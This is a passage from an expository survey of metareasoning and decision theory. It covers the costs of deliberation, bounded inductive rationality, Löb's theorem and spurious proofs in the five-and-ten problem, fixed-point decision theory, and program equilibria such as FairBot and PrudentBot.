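In another, an agent decides which acts to evaluate before choosing one. A robot can dig for gold worth 5, silver worth 3 or copper worth 2, or not dig, which saves a cost of 1. The chance of finding gold is 1/8, and the chances of finding silver and copper are 1/2 each. The robot has five units of time, and testing takes three units for silver and two for gold or copper. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, since copper could no longer change its choice. Otherwise it should test for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28 on average, and the next best is worth 2.25. Choosing the first test is NP-hard, even if every act has at most one test and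 all possible values are −1, 0 or 1.

In the remaining problem, an agent asks questions to find out what situation it is in. A robot at the edge of a gap has to know whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon before it can safely do anything but walk away. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because a "yes" would mean the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping an object and listening for it to land, even though it can't identify the gap from that test alone. Planning such questions is NP-hard even if each situation allows only one answer to each question. In general it is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

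These are worst-case results, and Conitzer and Sandholm don't offer them as an argument against metareasoning. An agent may do well with an approximate method, or with an exact one that is usually fast. Conitzer and Sandholm also suggest developing "meta-metareasoning" algorithms to control the metareasoning.

Most models of metareasoning assume that the agent knows how its environment works and lacks only the time to find the best plan. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) extends the decision process to agents that also have to learn about their environment. The state now consists of the situation, what the agent has learned about the environment, and how far it has planned. The agent can act in the world, from which it may learn something, or take a fixed penalty to plan further.

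Godara and Alemán apply this to a row of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The agent plans by exploring a tree of future plays and outcomes, one branch at a time. The number of possible partly explored trees grows exponentially with both the number of machines and the number of plays, so an exact solution is infeasible. They prove two theorems that rule out many of the possibilities. An optimal agent never does planning that leaves its next act unchanged, and exploring more of the tree never lowers the value the agent gives to an act. Even with these shortcuts, their solutions are approximate.

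The theorem about changing the next act is stricter than it may sound. In the earlier example, the planner was worth running even though it would confirm A 70% of the time. In Godara and Alemán's model, however, exploring a given branch has only one possible result, so an optimal agent explores it only if that result contributes to a change of mind. An agent could hardly know this before exploring the branch. The optimum therefore seems more useful as a standard for judging agents than as a method for them to follow. Godara and Alemán leave open whether evolution, development or the agent itself does the optimising.

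### Metareasoning in language models

Training can teach an agent to select computations without solving these problems each time. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) describe work by De Sabbata and colleagues, who rewarded language models for reasoning that made the correct answer more likely and penalized them for every token, or piece of text, they used. The models learned to reason briefly about easy problems and at greater length about hard ones.

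Explicit metareasoning can also help a model that has had no special training for it. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) compared two agents, each with a controller that assigns work to other copies of the same language model. One controller first updates a short summary of progress, then proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and assigns the work. The other reads the full history and picks each action in a single step. Both agents had the same workers and the same limit on model calls, including the controller's own. The limit was 1,200 calls per problem on ProgramBench, where agents reconstruct computer programs, and 100 on the other three tests.

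The table gives scores in per cent, with the single-step controller first and the staged controller second:

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced (proofs) | 82.7, 91.3 | 93.3, 94.6 | 78.0, 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 77.5, 84.2 | 75.8, 79.2 | 77.5, 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini (long reasoning problems) | 53.5, 62.7 | 64.7, 65.1 | 65.3, 66.5 |
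| ProgramBench | 46.9, 48.7 | 63.7, 71.5 | 65.3, 67.2 |

The staged controller did better in all twelve comparisons, although some gaps were small. Opus 4.8's gain on ARC-AGI-2, for example, was three puzzles out of 120. But when Dahal and colleagues allowed only 400 calls on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 scored lower with the staged controller (56.6%) than with the single-step one (62.7%).

Part of the gain may come from persistence. On ProgramBench, the single-step controller with GPT-5.5 stopped after using about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the staged controllers used roughly their whole allowance. But persistence isn't the full explanation, because the single-step controller with Opus 4.8 doubled its calls as its allowance grew and improved by less than three points. The experiment can't separate the effect of the stages from those of the short summary and the controller's use of memory. It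 also doesn't test Russell and Wefald's formula, because the staged controller roughly estimates each option's value instead of calculating it.

### Selection by track record

An agent that faces many problems can judge its procedures by their results. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets out conditions for doing this rationally. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward it will get and then receives the actual reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and estimates its reward. Any procedure that outputs both can be a hypothesis, so the routines for EDT and CDT qualify if they output a reward estimate along with their choice.

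The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It tests a hypothesis by taking the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over its tests, of the actual reward minus the promised one. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
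- *Coverage.* It rejects each hypothesis only finitely many times, unless the hypothesis's record falls without limit.

An agent must therefore keep testing a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent itself expects, and may keep rejecting it only if those predictions keep turning out to be too high.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent as an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth, which limits how much it can bid. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that has lost everything can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards in the long run.

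This approach doesn't require coherent probabilities for unfinished calculations. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed payment and a bet that pays the value of a distant binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to take the fixed payment when that is above one half and the bet when it is below.

### When rewards depend on the choice

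Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, and a perfect predictor makes a new forecast each time. One hypothesis recommends one-boxing and promises $1,000,000. The agent receives that amount whenever it one-boxes, so it can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After that, its estimates are never below $1,000,000, and to avoid overestimating, it has to earn that much on average, which requires one-boxing almost every time.

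A CDT hypothesis might promise $1,001,000 for taking both boxes, because the opaque box has been full in nearly every round. Whenever the agent tests the hypothesis, the predictor foresees the test and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000 and the hypothesis's record falls by $1,000,000. If the hypothesis promises only $1,000, the promise is accurate, but it never outbids the hypothesis that recommends one-boxing.

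Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally side with EDT in such problems. A defender of CDT will object that the method is biased, because it compares rewards from rounds where the agent one-boxes with rewards from rounds where it two-boxes, and the boxes' contents differ between the two. In every round, taking both boxes would have earned $1,000 more than taking one. By design, the theory leaves out what the agent would have earned from an option it didn't take, so selection by track record isn't a neutral way to choose between EDT and CDT.

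The agent also differs from the EDT agents in Sjölander's model. Suppose his predictor, which looks only at education, makes the same forecast about this agent every time. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing can then promise $1,001,000 if the box is always full, or $1,000 if it is always empty, and keep its promise. The agent learns to two-box in either case, while an EDT agent that relies on the predictor's record with other people would one-box. A hypothesis's track record depends on whether the forecasts vary with the agent's own choices from one round to the next.

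There are also problems in which an agent can't consistently know what its options are worth. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a safe option pays ½, and a risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew it would choose the safe option would see that the risky one was worth 1 and choose that instead, but if it knew it would choose the risky option, it would see that it was worth 0 and choose the safe one. An agent that judges options by their track record avoids this contradiction. The risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the safe one.

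When the rewards depend on another learning agent, the two conditions don't determine what happens. With the payoffs from the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents can learn to cooperate almost every time and earn about $2 each per round, or to defect almost every time and earn little more than $1. The conditions guarantee each player only the $1 that it can secure by defecting. They also apply only to the long run, not to any particular round, so they can't guide an agent that faces Newcomb's problem once.

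### The regress

Whatever selects a procedure is a procedure too. In the earlier example, the best plan was worth 63.5 and acting on the heuristic was worth 60. If comparing the four plans reduces the value by 5, the agent ends up with 58.5, which is less than it would have got by acting on the heuristic. It could first work out whether the comparison is worthwhile, but that also takes time, so it would have to ask whether working that out is worthwhile, and so on.

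Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) state this objection precisely in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Let U(π) be the utility of a policy π and C(π) the cost of evaluating it. An agent that finds it too hard to maximise U(π) is supposed to maximise U(π) − C(π) instead. But if we define U′(π) as U(π) − C(π), maximising U′(π) is another full optimisation problem. It is typically harder than the original, and solving it has a cost C′(π) that the agent hasn't counted. Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully account for its own deliberation costs, although they accept that metareasoning can be useful in practice.

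Their solution is to leave the cost out of the agent's reasoning. The agent tries to maximise U until it unexpectedly runs out of time or memory, and then uses the best policy it has found. To an observer, it looks as if the agent had balanced utability against cost. This works only if the agent always has a usable answer ready and something outside its own reasoning interrupts it, so it doesn't help an agent that has to decide for itself when to stop.

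### Lipman's fixed point

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) asks whether an economist can consistently describe an agent as choosing the best procedure when the agent can't always identify the best act. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows these terms but not whether the number is prime, so it can also test the number. If it is unsure how well its calculator would handle the test, it has other options, such as buying a book of algorithms.

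Lipman starts with the set of acts, adds every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about them, then adds every procedure for reducing its uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. He looks for a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about that set. The finite levels may not be enough to reach one, because a procedure could use a computation from every level and so belong to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the sequence through the transfinite ordinals, which extend beyond the finite numbers, and proves that it always reaches a fixed point.

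The proof assumes a limit on how much information a single computation can use. Without this limit, every set of possible states would have a computation that checks whether the true state is in it. A collection of states always has more subsets than members, so no collection could be large enough to describe the agent's uncertainty about all these computations. The assumption is mild because the limit can be infinitely large. If the limit is finite, each computation has finitely many possible results, and each procedure has a bounded number of steps, then the finite levels are enough. A physical computer with a deadline plausibly meets these conditions.

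Lipman also assumes that an agent always takes the option it perceives as best. Ortega and colleagues' objection suggests that finding the best option in such an enormous set would itself take a lot of computation. Lipman can reply that any difficulty in finding it is part of the agent's uncertainty, and that the fixed point already includes every way of dealing with that uncertainty. This makes the description consistent, but it doesn't give a programmer a procedure to run, because the economist constructs the levels and the agent never works through them.

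### Uncertainty at every level

An agent with unlimited computing power also faces a regress. If it is unsure between EDT and CDT, it needs a rule for combining them. It may also be unsure which rule is right, and then it needs a further rule for combining those rules, and so on. *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty* (Trammell 2021) gives conditions under which this hierarchy converges on a definite value for each act.

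Suppose, for example, that EDT gives an act a score of 100 and CDT gives it 0. At every level above, two rules each combine the pair of scores from the level below. Rule P gives 70% of the weight to the first score, and rule Q gives it 40%.

| Level | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Theories | 100 (EDT) | 0 (CDT) |
| Rules for combining theories | 70 (P) | 40 (Q) |
| Rules for combining those rules | 61 (P) | 52 (Q) |
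| Next level | 58.3 (P) | 55.6 (Q) |

The gap shrinks by 70% at each level, and both scores approach about 57.1. The agent never becomes certain of any rule, but its uncertainty affects the scores less at each level.

Trammell's result requires scores that measure how much better one act is than another, a finite set of acts, and some conditions that are too weak to pick out a particular decision theory. The conditions can be weaker still if the hierarchy continues through the transfinite ordinals. If an agent took seriously a rule that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, it would not have the scores the result requires. Convergence can also fail in the made-up case. If rule P always copied the first score and rule Q always copied the second, much as My Favourite Theory follows a single theory, the scores would stay at 100 and 0 forever. Even where the scores converge, an agent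 with limited time still has to calculate them.

### Following a rule without choosing it

The remaining answer is to stop the regress at a rule that the agent follows without having selected it. The routine that reads the interpreter's slot is already such a rule. Similarly, Dahal and colleagues programmed their controller to go through its stages, and Oesterheld and colleagues' agent doesn't decide whether to hold an auction.

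Some philosophers similarly argue that at least one norm applies to every agent, whatever the agent believes about norms, so an agent doesn't need a further norm to justify following it. This argument assumes that a norm can bind an agent that doubts or rejects it.

For an artificial agent, the designer can choose the fixed rule. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* does this through bounded optimality, the search for the best program that a given machine can run. The designer compares programs by their results, which already reflect the time spent thinking, so the program doesn't have to calculate the effect of that time as it runs. This approach assumes that the designer can find the best program, or at least a good one, and knows enough about the environment to recognise it. Oesterheld and colleagues object that finding such a program is generally hard, and that the designer may face the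 same paradoxes as the agent.

Their own theory includes a result that explains why some fixed rule is needed. An agent that covers every hypothesis a computer can run within a certain time limit can't itself run within that limit, as long as it regularly has a real choice and expects less than the maximum reward, so it can't be one of the hypotheses it tests. The extra time it needs can grow as slowly as we like, so the selector need not take much longer to run than the procedures it selects from. A larger selector could test this one along with the other procedures, but then the larger selector would be untested.

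## When the agent, or another agent, can read the procedure

An interpreter that can look up the theory in its slot may also be able to read the routine that applies it, and so predict its own action. Other agents with a copy of the program could predict that action too. A simple agent that reasons about its own program can end up taking the smaller of two sums of money, while two agents that know each other's programs can end up cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both results rely on Löb's theorem.

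### How a program can describe itself

It might seem impossible for a program to contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. The solution is to store a description of part of the program, together with a way to rebuild the rest. This English instruction works the same way:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

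An instruction can quote only half of its own text and still lead anyone who obeys it to print the whole instruction. Programmers call this trick quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A program can also keep the rebuilt text in memory and reason about it instead of printing it. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a programmer add this ability to any program. Yudkowsky and Soares used the theorem for FDT's self-referring model.

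Having the text is not the same as knowing the output. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, considers an agent and a world that are both programs without inputs, so their code alone determines what they return. The agent usually can't deduce its own output in advance, but it settles the matter by returning something. In Newcomb's problem, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, it might prove:

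- If agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000.
- If agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000.

The agent then returns 1. It can prove these statements even if the predictor's program looks nothing like its own, as long as it can prove that the two programs have the same output. An agent like this would not need a programmer to draw the logical graph that FDT requires, because it would work out the dependence from the code.

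### Evaluating an act one won't do

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss a much simpler choice, the five-and-ten problem, in an essay published by MIRI, a research institute. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

By the standard rules of probability, an agent that knows its own code should already be certain of what it will do. Suppose it knows that it will take the $10. To compare the alternatives, an EDT agent needs probabilities conditional on taking the $5:

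P(outcome | take $5) = P(outcome and take $5) / P(take $5) = 0/0

If an agent is certain it will reject an act, it can't evaluate that act by conditioning on it, because doing so means dividing by zero. A CDT agent avoids the division by setting its act with the do-operator, but it needs a model in which someone has already marked the act and separated it from everything else. Demski and Garrabrant point out that making this separation is most of the difficulty.

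A small chance of a hardware fault would prevent division by zero when an agent conditions on an action it would otherwise never take, but the answer could still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, it expects to be malfunctioning, which would have many other bad results. It could therefore go left forever, even if the right-hand path is better.

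Forcing the agent to try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict, gives it real data. But an act tried as an experiment can have different results from the same act done regularly. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, but the agent won't get the job if its code makes it steal regularly.

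### Löb's theorem

An agent could also compare acts by looking for proofs about them. Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can express statements about what programs do and about what PA itself can prove.

By Löb's theorem, if a system like PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P. So it can prove such a statement only when it can already prove P, though we might expect a reliable system to prove it for every P.

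The proof uses self-description:

1. Build a statement S that means "if S is provable, then P".
2. If S is provable, PA can also prove that S is provable. Putting these together, it can prove P.
3. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if S is provable, then P is true.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is S itself, so we have proved S.
5. S is therefore provable, and P follows by step 3.

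Logicians also use the theorem to show how little an agent can prove about the reliability of a successor that reasons as it does.

### The five-and-ten problem line by line

In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the universe pays whatever the agent picks, and each program has access to the other's code:

```
universe():
    return agent()

agent():
    search a very long list of possible proofs
    if one of them proves, for some x greater than y,
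        "if agent() = 5 then universe() = x, and
         if agent() = 10 then universe() = y":
            return 5
    return 10
```

This looks safe because the agent takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 is better. Let P be the statement "if agent() = 5 then universe() = 5, and if agent() = 10 then universe() = 0". In logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false.

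1. Suppose that P has a proof on the list.
2. The agent finds this proof, or another that favours the $5, and returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, simply because its "if" part is false.
5. Hence, if P is provable, P is true. PA can prove this by going through steps 1 to 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
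7. If the list is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every statement the agent proves is true, including "If I take the $10, I get $0", which is true because the agent never takes the $10. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the proof contains no error. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious.

The program above treats the two acts differently, since the $10 is its default. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses an agent that treats them more alike, searching for a proof of each act's utility and picking the act with the highest. (UDT is updateless decision theory.) The spurious argument still works if the agent knows enough about its search order. In particular, it must know that if "taking the $10 yields $0" is provable, it will find that proof before any proof of a different figure. Without some such condition, the agent could prove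 in the same way that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

Searching for short proofs first solves the simple case, because the true figures have very short proofs. However, *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows that this solution is fragile. The agent in Slepnev's example receives a proof from another program and acts on it if it is valid. A proof can't quote itself in full, so the statement it proves refers to the program that generates the proof. By Löb's theorem, there is then a valid proof that makes the agent take 5 instead of 10. If we add a long, irrelevant calculation to the branch that pays 10, the proof of the true figures gets longer, but the spurious proof stays about the same length because it doesn't depend on that branch.

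### Keeping the agent from predicting itself

The spurious proof works by showing that the agent won't take the $10. One remedy is to make such a proof impossible by having the agent do anything it proves it won't do. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives a procedure based on an idea he developed with Vladimir Nesov:

1. If PA proves "agent() ≠ a" for some act a, do a.
2. Otherwise, for each act a, find a utility u such that PA proves "if agent() = a then universe() = u".
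3. Do the act with the highest u.

Step 1 is known as "playing chicken with the universe." Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 yields $0. From the universe's code, PA also proves that taking the $10 yields $10. Taking the $10 can't yield both amounts, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take it. Step 1 would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false. As long as PA proves only truths, the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10. The same reasoning shows that it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

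The agent's choice is still determined, and someone using stronger axioms can prove what it will be, but the agent can't prove it with its own axioms. Benson-Tilsen dislikes having an agent sabotage its self-knowledge this way, and notes that it isn't clear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code. The rule also requires the agent to know when no proof exists, which no computer can always find out. Slepnev therefore gives his agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will ever stop.

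A careful search order can replace the explicit rule. Benson-Tilsen's agent tries possible utilities for each act in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. If it could prove that it won't do an act, it could prove every utility for that act, so it would keep whichever it tried first. For example, if it tries $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill, it takes the $5. If it always starts with the highest possible utility, a spurious utility can only be too high. If that led the agent to do the act, it would be doing something it had proved it wouldn't do, which can't happen if PA proves only truths.

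Benson-Tilsen proves that starting from the top is the only order that guarantees the best act when the designer knows just the possible acts and utilities. He regards this order as another form of playing chicken. According to *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Benja Fallenstein checked that a related guarantee should hold for agents that use the explicit rule and for agents that search downwards.

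The guarantee requires that the payoff depend only on the act. Suppose one act always pays $5, and a risky act pays $0 if PA can prove that the agent won't do it and $10 otherwise. To prove that the risky act pays $10, PA would have to prove that if it's provable that the agent won't do the risky act, then the agent won't do it. By Löb's theorem, PA would then also prove that the agent won't do it. An agent that looks for proofs of the highest payoff first never finds such a proof for the risky act, so it takes the $5. Yet PA can't prove that the agent will refuse the risky act, so an outsider would say that this act would have paid $10.

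Another idea is to use proof length to identify the real consequences of an act. If "doing this yields $0" has a much shorter proof than "I won't do this", then perhaps the act really would yield $0. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent for which this fails. Act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while act 2 pays 5. The agent does act 1 if PA proves that act 1 pays 10, and otherwise does act 2. Such a proof would let PA prove that the agent does act 1 and gets 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This argument can be carried out within PA, so PA proves that act 1 pays 0, and it has no proof at all that the agent won't do act 1. But if PA is consistent, as mathematicians are confident it is, act 1 would pay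 10.

### Treating the act as an unknown symbol

In Nesov's *notion of preference in ambient control* (2010), the agent refers to its own act by a symbol, A. It can prove that A equals one of its possible acts, but not which one, so every option looks possible to it. It looks for a statement such as "if A = take $10, then the utility is 10" and then carries out the act named there. This describes what a successful proof-searching agent does, but something, such as a short search or the chicken rule, still has to keep A unknown.

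A more drastic version replaces the agent in the world program with a variable X and calculates the result for each possible X. The calculation never refers to the agent's actual action, so no spurious proof can arise. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent compares 5 with 10.

The drawback is that someone has to find every place where X belongs. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a differently written program with the same output as the agent, replacing only the visible call to the agent leaves the forecast fixed. Two-boxing then comes out $1,000 ahead, as it does for a CDT agent. Benson-Tilsen notes that substituting other policies would give correct answers in his simple universe, but he searches for proofs about the agent's actual output because he wants to understand agents that can recognise their copies by logic.

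### Credences about a present choice

Philosophers had already argued about whether a deliberating agent can have a credence about what it will choose. Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction". In his view, if an agent is sure that it will choose rationally and has worked out which act is rational, it can no longer regard the other acts as things it might do, so its decision theory has no alternatives to compare.

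Bets on one's own acts are peculiar too. Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket that pays $1 if it takes the $10 bill. The agent should pay almost $1 for the ticket, because it can make sure that it wins. The price reflects what the agent wants to do, so we can't infer any earlier credence from it. Spohn similarly argued in the 1970s that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration, because those probabilities play no part in the choice.

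James Joyce replies that such bets show a flaw in using bets to measure belief. In his view, agents do have beliefs about their own decisions, and these beliefs are self-fulfilling, because an agent's conviction that it will do something helps bring that about. The beliefs help explain how a decision leads to an act, but they don't justify the act.

Levi also complained that CDT requires agents to predict their own acts. Joyce denies this, and he is clearly right about Newcomb's problem, but in the Psychopath Button an agent's credence about the act can affect CDT's answer. Let r be Paul's credence that he will press, and suppose that 95% of people who press are psychopaths and practically nobody else is. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.95r. With the earlier utilities of 1 and −100, pressing is worth 1 − 101 × 0.95r under CDT, which falls as r rises and is positive only if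 r is below about 1%.

The designer of an artificial agent decides whether it stores a probability for its present act. Levi's position fits an agent that uses the chicken rule, which prevents it from proving what it will do. An agent could instead use the self-fulfilling beliefs that Joyce describes.

### Choosing among self-confirming beliefs

Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) does this. Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, credits the idea mainly to Garrabrant and others. An ordinary agent starts with a probability distribution. A FixDT agent starts with a function b that takes a distribution p and returns what would actually happen if the agent believed p. The agent then settles on a distribution that meets two conditions:

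- *Epistemic.* The belief must not refute itself, so p = b(p). Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of b.
- *Instrumental.* Among the fixed points, the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility.

If an event happens exactly when the agent gives it a probability below one half, no probability the agent gives it can be right. Demski therefore requires b to be continuous, with no sudden jumps, which guarantees a fixed point.

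Acts are events that depend on the agent's beliefs. In the five-and-ten problem, let p be the agent's probability that its hand will take the $10, and let f(p) be the probability that it does. If f has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1, the agent compares their expected payoffs of $5, $7.50 and $10 and chooses to believe that it will take the $10. It never conditions on an act with probability zero, so it doesn't divide by zero.

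The agent still has to know f. Demski had hoped that it could learn from experience which events it controls, but he is pessimistic. A reviewer of his post suggests two formulas that show the difficulty. Both have fixed points at 0, ½ and 1:

| How the hand responds | Result if p = 0.9 | Where an agent that corrects its errors ends up |
|---|---|---|
| f(p) = ½ + ½ ∛(2p − 1) | 0.96 | Near 1 |
| f(p) = ½ + ½ (2p − 1)³ | 0.76 | Near ½ |

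With the cube root, an agent that predicts a 90% chance of taking the $10 sees itself take it more often than that, so it raises its estimate and ends up near certainty. With the cube, it sees itself take the $10 less often than it predicted, so it lowers its estimate and drifts towards 50%. Certainty is still a fixed point with the cube, but errors move the agent away from it.

A bad hypothesis can also keep the agent from finding evidence against it. Suppose the real b has a good fixed point and a bad one, and under a rival hypothesis b moves every belief halfway towards the bad one. If the agent gives the rival enough weight, the good fixed point disappears. The agent then always settles on the bad point, where the two hypotheses make the same prediction, so no observation can be evidence against the rival.

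Biasing the agent's beliefs or its motors towards good outcomes would make those outcomes easier to learn. But biased beliefs are inaccurate. Demski imagines a news network that lowers its forecasts of bank runs by 10% to prevent some, until viewers notice and add the 10% back. If the motors do the correcting, they are making the decision themselves. The reviewer is more optimistic and sketches how an agent could learn which of two systems it controls, provided it chooses only among fixed points that errors lead towards. Demski worries that those fixed points may be terrible.

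### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each player in a game submits a program, and each program can read the others before it acts. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program.

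In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs, suppose each player submits this program:

```
if the other program's text is the same as mine: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Both cooperate and get $2. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most $1. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had described programs like this in the 1980s.

Tennenholtz generalises the result to any finite game. The programs can achieve any combination of average payoffs that the players could produce by choosing their moves independently, randomly or not, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. If one player submits a different program, the other players' programs punish that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can secure $1, so one equilibrium has the first player defecting 40% of the time and the second always cooperating,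 for average payoffs of $2.40 and $1.20. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Comparing texts is a crude test, because two programs that differ only in a variable name would defect against each other. A program could instead simulate the other and copy what it does, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever.

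### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues describe a program called FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, each looks for a proof that the other cooperates, and we might expect neither to find one and both to defect. Suppose different programmers wrote them, and call them F and G. Let A be "F cooperates with G" and B be "G cooperates with F".

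1. F cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so if B is provable, A is true.
2. In the same way, if A is provable, B is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true.
4. PA can prove step 3 from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".
5. F and G find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

As in the five-and-ten problem, a statement is true because the agents would act on a proof of it, and the result depends on what they would do. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so here Löb's theorem leads to cooperation.

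*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD with a large enough limit both defect, even though this rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. A proof that CUPOD defects against its copy would make it defect, so that statement is true if it can be proved within the limit. A version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs then implies that the statement is true.

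The limit on proof length affects even simple cases. If CUPOD can search only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because proving that the program defects takes more than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it would earn another dollar by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof needs an extra axiom, that PA is consistent. FairBot, for example, defects when it finds no proof of cooperation, and showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA doesn't prove falsehoods.

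The table shows what each program earns:

| Program | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Exact copy | Copy with different wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | $3 | $1 | $2 | $1 |
| FairBot | $2 | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| PrudentBot | $3 | $1 | $2 | $2 |

No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program.

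### What cooperation by proof requires

The program that others read must be the program that runs. Tennenholtz's set-up ensures this because a computer reads and runs the same files. Without this guarantee, a player could display FairBot, run a program that always defects and collect $3. Barasz and colleagues list perfectly reliable exchange of code as the most artificial part of their set-up, followed by the enormous computations it might need. They say their theorems do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Sjölander's predictor needs much less, since it can forecast from outward signs of the agent's decision theory.

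The code must also be simple enough for the other program to prove things about it. Barasz and colleagues prove their theorems for agents with unlimited time, and say the theorems all carry over to limited agents with suitable settings. But Critch and colleagues think it remains unclear whether existing logic is enough to build limited versions of every agent of this type, although limited FairBots do cooperate. The programs don't need to use the same programming language, or even the same axioms, as long as they have enough in common for the argument to work.

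Simulation can avoid long proofs if it has a way to stop. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. If the probability is 1%, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after about 100 steps on average, and both cooperate. An opponent that always defects against this program gets $3 in 1% of games and $1 in the rest, an average of $1.02. Critch and colleagues argue that proof-based programs can be even more efficient if they first test hypotheses that cut the circular reasoning short.

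Oesterheld's programs work mainly for two players and reach only some of Tennenholtz's equilibria. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extended these programs to larger games and showed that simulation can achieve Tennenholtz's full range of payoffs if the programs share a source of random numbers, but not otherwise. Bargaining is harder for proof-based programs. Barasz and colleagues leave open how these programs should choose among several good outcomes, or how three of them could agree to divide a prize.

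An agent can also do worse because another agent can read its decision procedure. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If Alice is a CDT or EDT agent, she shows a low card because doing so costs her nothing. But if Bob knows how she decides, he can infer that any card she hides is high, and she then loses $1, so her average loss is 50 cents. If she is an updateless agent, she never shows her card, so Bob always says one half and she loses only 25 cents.

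## Whether a decision theory recommends keeping itself

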